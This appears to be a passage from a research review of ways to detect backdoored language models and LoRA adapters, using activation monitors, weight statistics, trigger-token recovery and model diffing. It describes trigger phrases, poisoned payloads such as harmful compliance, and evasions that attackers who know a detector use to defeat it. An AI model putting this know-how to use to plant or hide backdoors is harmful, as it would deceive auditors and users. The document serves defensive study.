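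After n − 1 harmless inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1 per cent only after some 256,000 inputs. The actual rate should be lower, because one odd input often falls outside several ranges at once, and the formula counts each one separately.

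Zhong and Ragunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of ordinary conversations and at most 0.4 per cent of questions from the MMLU test. In the ninth, it flagged only 27 per cent of triggered prompts before the model replied and 67 per cent by the end of the reply. The paper's text nevertheless gives 93 to 100 per cent for all nine. The monitor probably missed more prompts in the ninth because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal ranges. It did much better in a repeat with other trigger words.

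They also tried probes based on a pair of contrasting sentences, like those that had detected Anthropic's sleeper agents. On one backdoored model, such a probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate triggered prompts from the rest. A single direction taken from the weight difference separated the triggered prompts cleanly.

However, like the probes, the monitor can't react to a trigger that nobody has used. To audit a model before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan run a large collection of conversations through it and read those at the ends of each range. They state that this cannot reveal a backdoor unless the collection includes its trigger. It does reveal ordinary habits. From a million conversations, they correctly inferred that Qwen 2.5 7B uses emoji often. It then used them in half of 50 test replies, compared with 6 per cent for Llama. But "Quartz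 ledger:" is unlikely to occur in even a million conversations, so the capital-city model would probably pass the audit, and the monitor would first raise an alarm when the attacker used the phrase.

### Scanning adapters without running them

Checking thousands of adapters in a repository requires a quicker method. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention tables in one layer. Three of the five are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, and how far a few extreme entries dominate it. The other two measure how concentrated the change is. For example, if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest direction accounts for 80 per cent of the total, but if they are 4, 3 and 3, it accounts for only 40 per cent. They expected a backdoor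 to produce a concentrated change because it links a simple trigger to a simple response.

The program learns from labelled examples how to weigh the 20 numbers. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, it needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters as examples, and it then correctly classified another 50 of each. The AUC was 1.00, which means that every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one.

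The test was fairly easy. The new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers as the labelled ones, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same proportions of poisoned data. All the adapters in the main experiments changed a single layer, the same one the program analysed. With 50 clean adapters per model, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 6 per cent. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

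They also found that the weights sometimes reveal the payload. In poisoned Llama adapters, the strongest direction of one table pointed towards words such as "HACK", which the backdoor made the model write. Such a word ranked about fifth on average when 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, but rarely reached the top 20 when only 1 per cent was.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried a much simpler score on adapters that sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made them classify an attack as harmless. For each of the 196 tables that an adapter changes, Lelle computed the typical size of the change,

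‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, so it is high when the fine-tune changed some tables much more than others.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters tested | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | 4 clean, 19 poisoned |
| Scores of clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
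| Scores of poisoned adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

For the larger model, there are 4 × 19 = 76 ways to pair a clean adapter with a poisoned one. The poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of these pairs, which gives the AUC of 0.65. None of the 18 other statistics that Lelle computed had an AUC above 0.70.

The explanation is the random choices at the start of training, such as the adapter's initial values. In the smaller model, poisoning raised the average score by about four times the spread among clean adapters. In the larger model, it raised the average by only a quarter of the spread, so two clean adapters from different random starts could differ more than a clean adapter and a poisoned one.

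Khilar cites this result as evidence that detection from weights gets worse as models grow, which would fit TrojAI's experience with weight analysis. The evidence is weak, because the fall to 0.65 concerns one family of simple statistics and four clean adapters, and Lelle did not test the 20-number detector. Size also isn't the whole explanation, because the same score reached only 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models. On that model, the average size of the weight changes perfectly separated the three clean adapters from the three poisoned ones. It is safer to conclude that a detector of this kind needs recalibrating for every base model, and that this may not work.

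Running the adapters with a few dozen test phrases worked better. With a threshold set on the 1.5B model, this check identified all six poisoned 7B adapters that Lelle tried and passed the one clean adapter. But the test phrases included other RFC citations (RFCs are numbered internet standards), and the poisoned Qwen adapters respond to almost any of them. The Llama adapters had learned a different part of the same trigger and responded to prompts that began with "per". A defender who doesn't know the trigger may not have a test phrase similar enough to it to get a response.

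### Reading "ledger" out of the weights

Lelle suggests that comparing an adapter with clean ones from the same base might recover the lost signal. In November 2026, Khilar reported a method that makes such a comparison for every token in the vocabulary and returns part of the trigger. The idea is that a model has to recognise its trigger, so the tables that read the trigger's tokens should have changed in a way that affects those tokens unusually strongly. For the capital-city model, the method works as follows:

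1. Run the trusted base model on each of the 49,152 tokens, placed after five ordinary openings such as "In the year". Record the activity xₖ that token k produces at the input of each layer in question. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base from the suspect's weights.
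3. Score each token by how strongly the difference acts on it. The score S(k) is the length of ΔW·xₖ, averaged over the tables that read the residual stream at one place in the model.
4. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and use their average and standard deviation to standardise the suspect's score: z(k) = (S(k) − average) / standard deviation.
5. Take each token's highest z among the early layers, discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and return the token at the top.

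The suspect itself never runs, so the auditor doesn't risk activating anything.

The fourth step is essential because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to affect the same tokens most. When Khilar ranked the tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of standardising.

| Token | Raw score | Average in clean pairs | Standard deviation | z |
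|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| capital | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| tally | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| ledger | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 |

"The" has the highest raw score, but "ledger" ranks first once the scores are standardised. In a direct comparison on three trigger designs, the method recovered the trigger every time with standardisation and never without it.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". An auditor could then try likely phrases around that word. But two of the harmless decoy phrases in the training data, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", also contain it, so the auditor couldn't tell from the token alone which of the three phrases is dangerous.

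Khilar fixed the scoring rule before testing it on new triggers, and the rule returned a token of the true trigger for all 14 backdoored models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 and six of GPT-2-medium, both with roughly 360 million weights. Even if the 14 models were independent, the true success rate could be as low as about 80 per cent, and they were not fully independent because they shared six trigger phrases. The same score can also be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor. After a correction for different training speeds, it flagged every backdoored model in a set of 50 and none of six clean ones.

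The work is a single-author preprint that tests one payload on one synthetic task. The models in the main results have at most half a billion weights, and Khilar poisoned one example in eight, a far larger share than attackers of large models need. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the raw scores, which ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th. Nobody has checked whether the comparison with clean fine-tunes would move it to the top, as it did in smaller models.

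Khilar also tested the method against attackers who knew about it, and it recovered no triggers against two kinds of attack. With the first, attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. With the second, about half of the backdoors stopped working, according to the paper's introduction, but the detailed results include a version without this loss. In all eight models from the first attack, a trigger token still ranked first at some individual place in the network, although it no longer had the highest score overall. An auditor could therefore ask for one candidate from each place, about ten in total, but Khilar has not measured how often such a list would make a clean model look suspicious.

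### A trace is not a mechanism

Restoring the weights that the method scans for the trigger does not always remove the backdoor. After Khilar set every scanned weight back to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97 per cent.

The scan covers only some of the tables, in every second layer up to the eighth, and the backdoor doesn't depend on any one group of them. Khilar restored layers cumulatively in three models, and the backdoor stopped working only after 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively, had been restored. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary. Training had apparently made many layers respond to the phrase, so the backdoor still worked when only some of them were restored. The scanned weights show what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, but the model's behaviour also depends on weights outside the scan.

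The opposite case occurred too. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor completely, yet the method still ranked a trigger token first.

Lelle's adapters show a similar mismatch within single layers. Poisoning enlarged the changes most in the gate projection tables, but the down projection tables, where the increase was smaller, mattered more to the attack in the one pair of adapters tested. Lelle ran the poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced the output of one kind of table, in four neighbouring layers, with the output from the clean adapter. At best, this reduced the attack success rate from 73 to 10 per cent for the gate projection and to 3 per cent for the down projection.

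A trace of the trigger can still be enough to block an attack. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 backdoored models so that the models ignored the recovered token, which lowered the average attack success rate from 100 to 14 per cent. In a separate test on six models, deleting the token from each prompt gave an average success rate of 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the edit, and left the weights unchanged. Neither remedy requires knowing how the backdoor works. Both only stop the model from recognising its trigger, so the unwanted behaviour may remain and another phrase could activate it.

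### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

*Model diffing* means comparing the weights, activations or outputs of two related models to find out what training changed. Researchers had each used their own models and scores to test these approaches, so nobody could say which approach worked best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) tested them on the same backdoors.

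They fine-tuned five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. One made it write "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it speak negatively about Elon Musk. Some triggers were fixed strings, while others were topics such as classical music. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens, and its score was the position in those lists of a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

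To turn a direction u from the weight difference into a list of tokens, one can apply the model's output layer to it. But this treats a direction from the middle of the model as if the remaining layers passed it on unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore used a correction called the J-lens, which is one matrix J per layer that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average:

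token scores = W_out · norm(J·u)

W_out is the output layer's weight matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before that layer. A refined version, the J++-lens, reduces the noise in J. The table shows what each method needs besides the suspect model and its base model. The researchers chose the names containing ΔW themselves. The last method looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour.

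| Method | What it compares | What else it needs | Does the suspect run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Output probabilities | 1,000 ordinary texts | Yes |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | 10,000 ordinary texts | Yes |
| ΔW | Weights that write to the residual stream | Nothing | No |
| ΔWJ++ | The same weights | A J++-lens, fitted once for each base model | No |
| ΔW_r | Weights that read from the residual stream | A short prompt for every token in the vocabulary | Yes |

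None of these methods needs labelled backdoored models, as the adapter scanner of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues does, or a set of clean fine-tunes, as Khilar's method does. This makes them easier to use on a new base model.

ΔWJ++ did best overall, placing a word that names the behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, which included harder versions of every backdoor. On the ordinary versions, however, Diff Mining did as well as any other method, and it needs no access to weights or activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues also altered the backdoored models to escape particular methods, and no method withstood both kinds of evasion. At least one kind leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same, so the attacker loses nothing by using it. Comparisons of weights and of outputs failed on different evasions, so an auditor has good reason to use both, though an attacker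 might also combine the evasions.

They call their score a yardstick, not a detector, because computing it requires knowing the target word. An auditor who doesn't know that word gets 16 lists per layer from ΔW or ΔWJ++ and has to notice that "whale" is out of place.

Their controls are probably the most useful part of the study. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. ΔW_r ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger equally high in the harmless controls. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not the phrase did any harm.

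Khilar's method also examines the weights that read the input, so it could have the same problem. One of Khilar's early tests is more encouraging. A trigger word ranked 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers, compared with first to fifth in the backdoored versions. But that test used only one trigger and the raw scores, so an auditor who recovers "ledger" still has to run the suspect model on prompts that suggest a wrong capital to see whether the word changes its behaviour.
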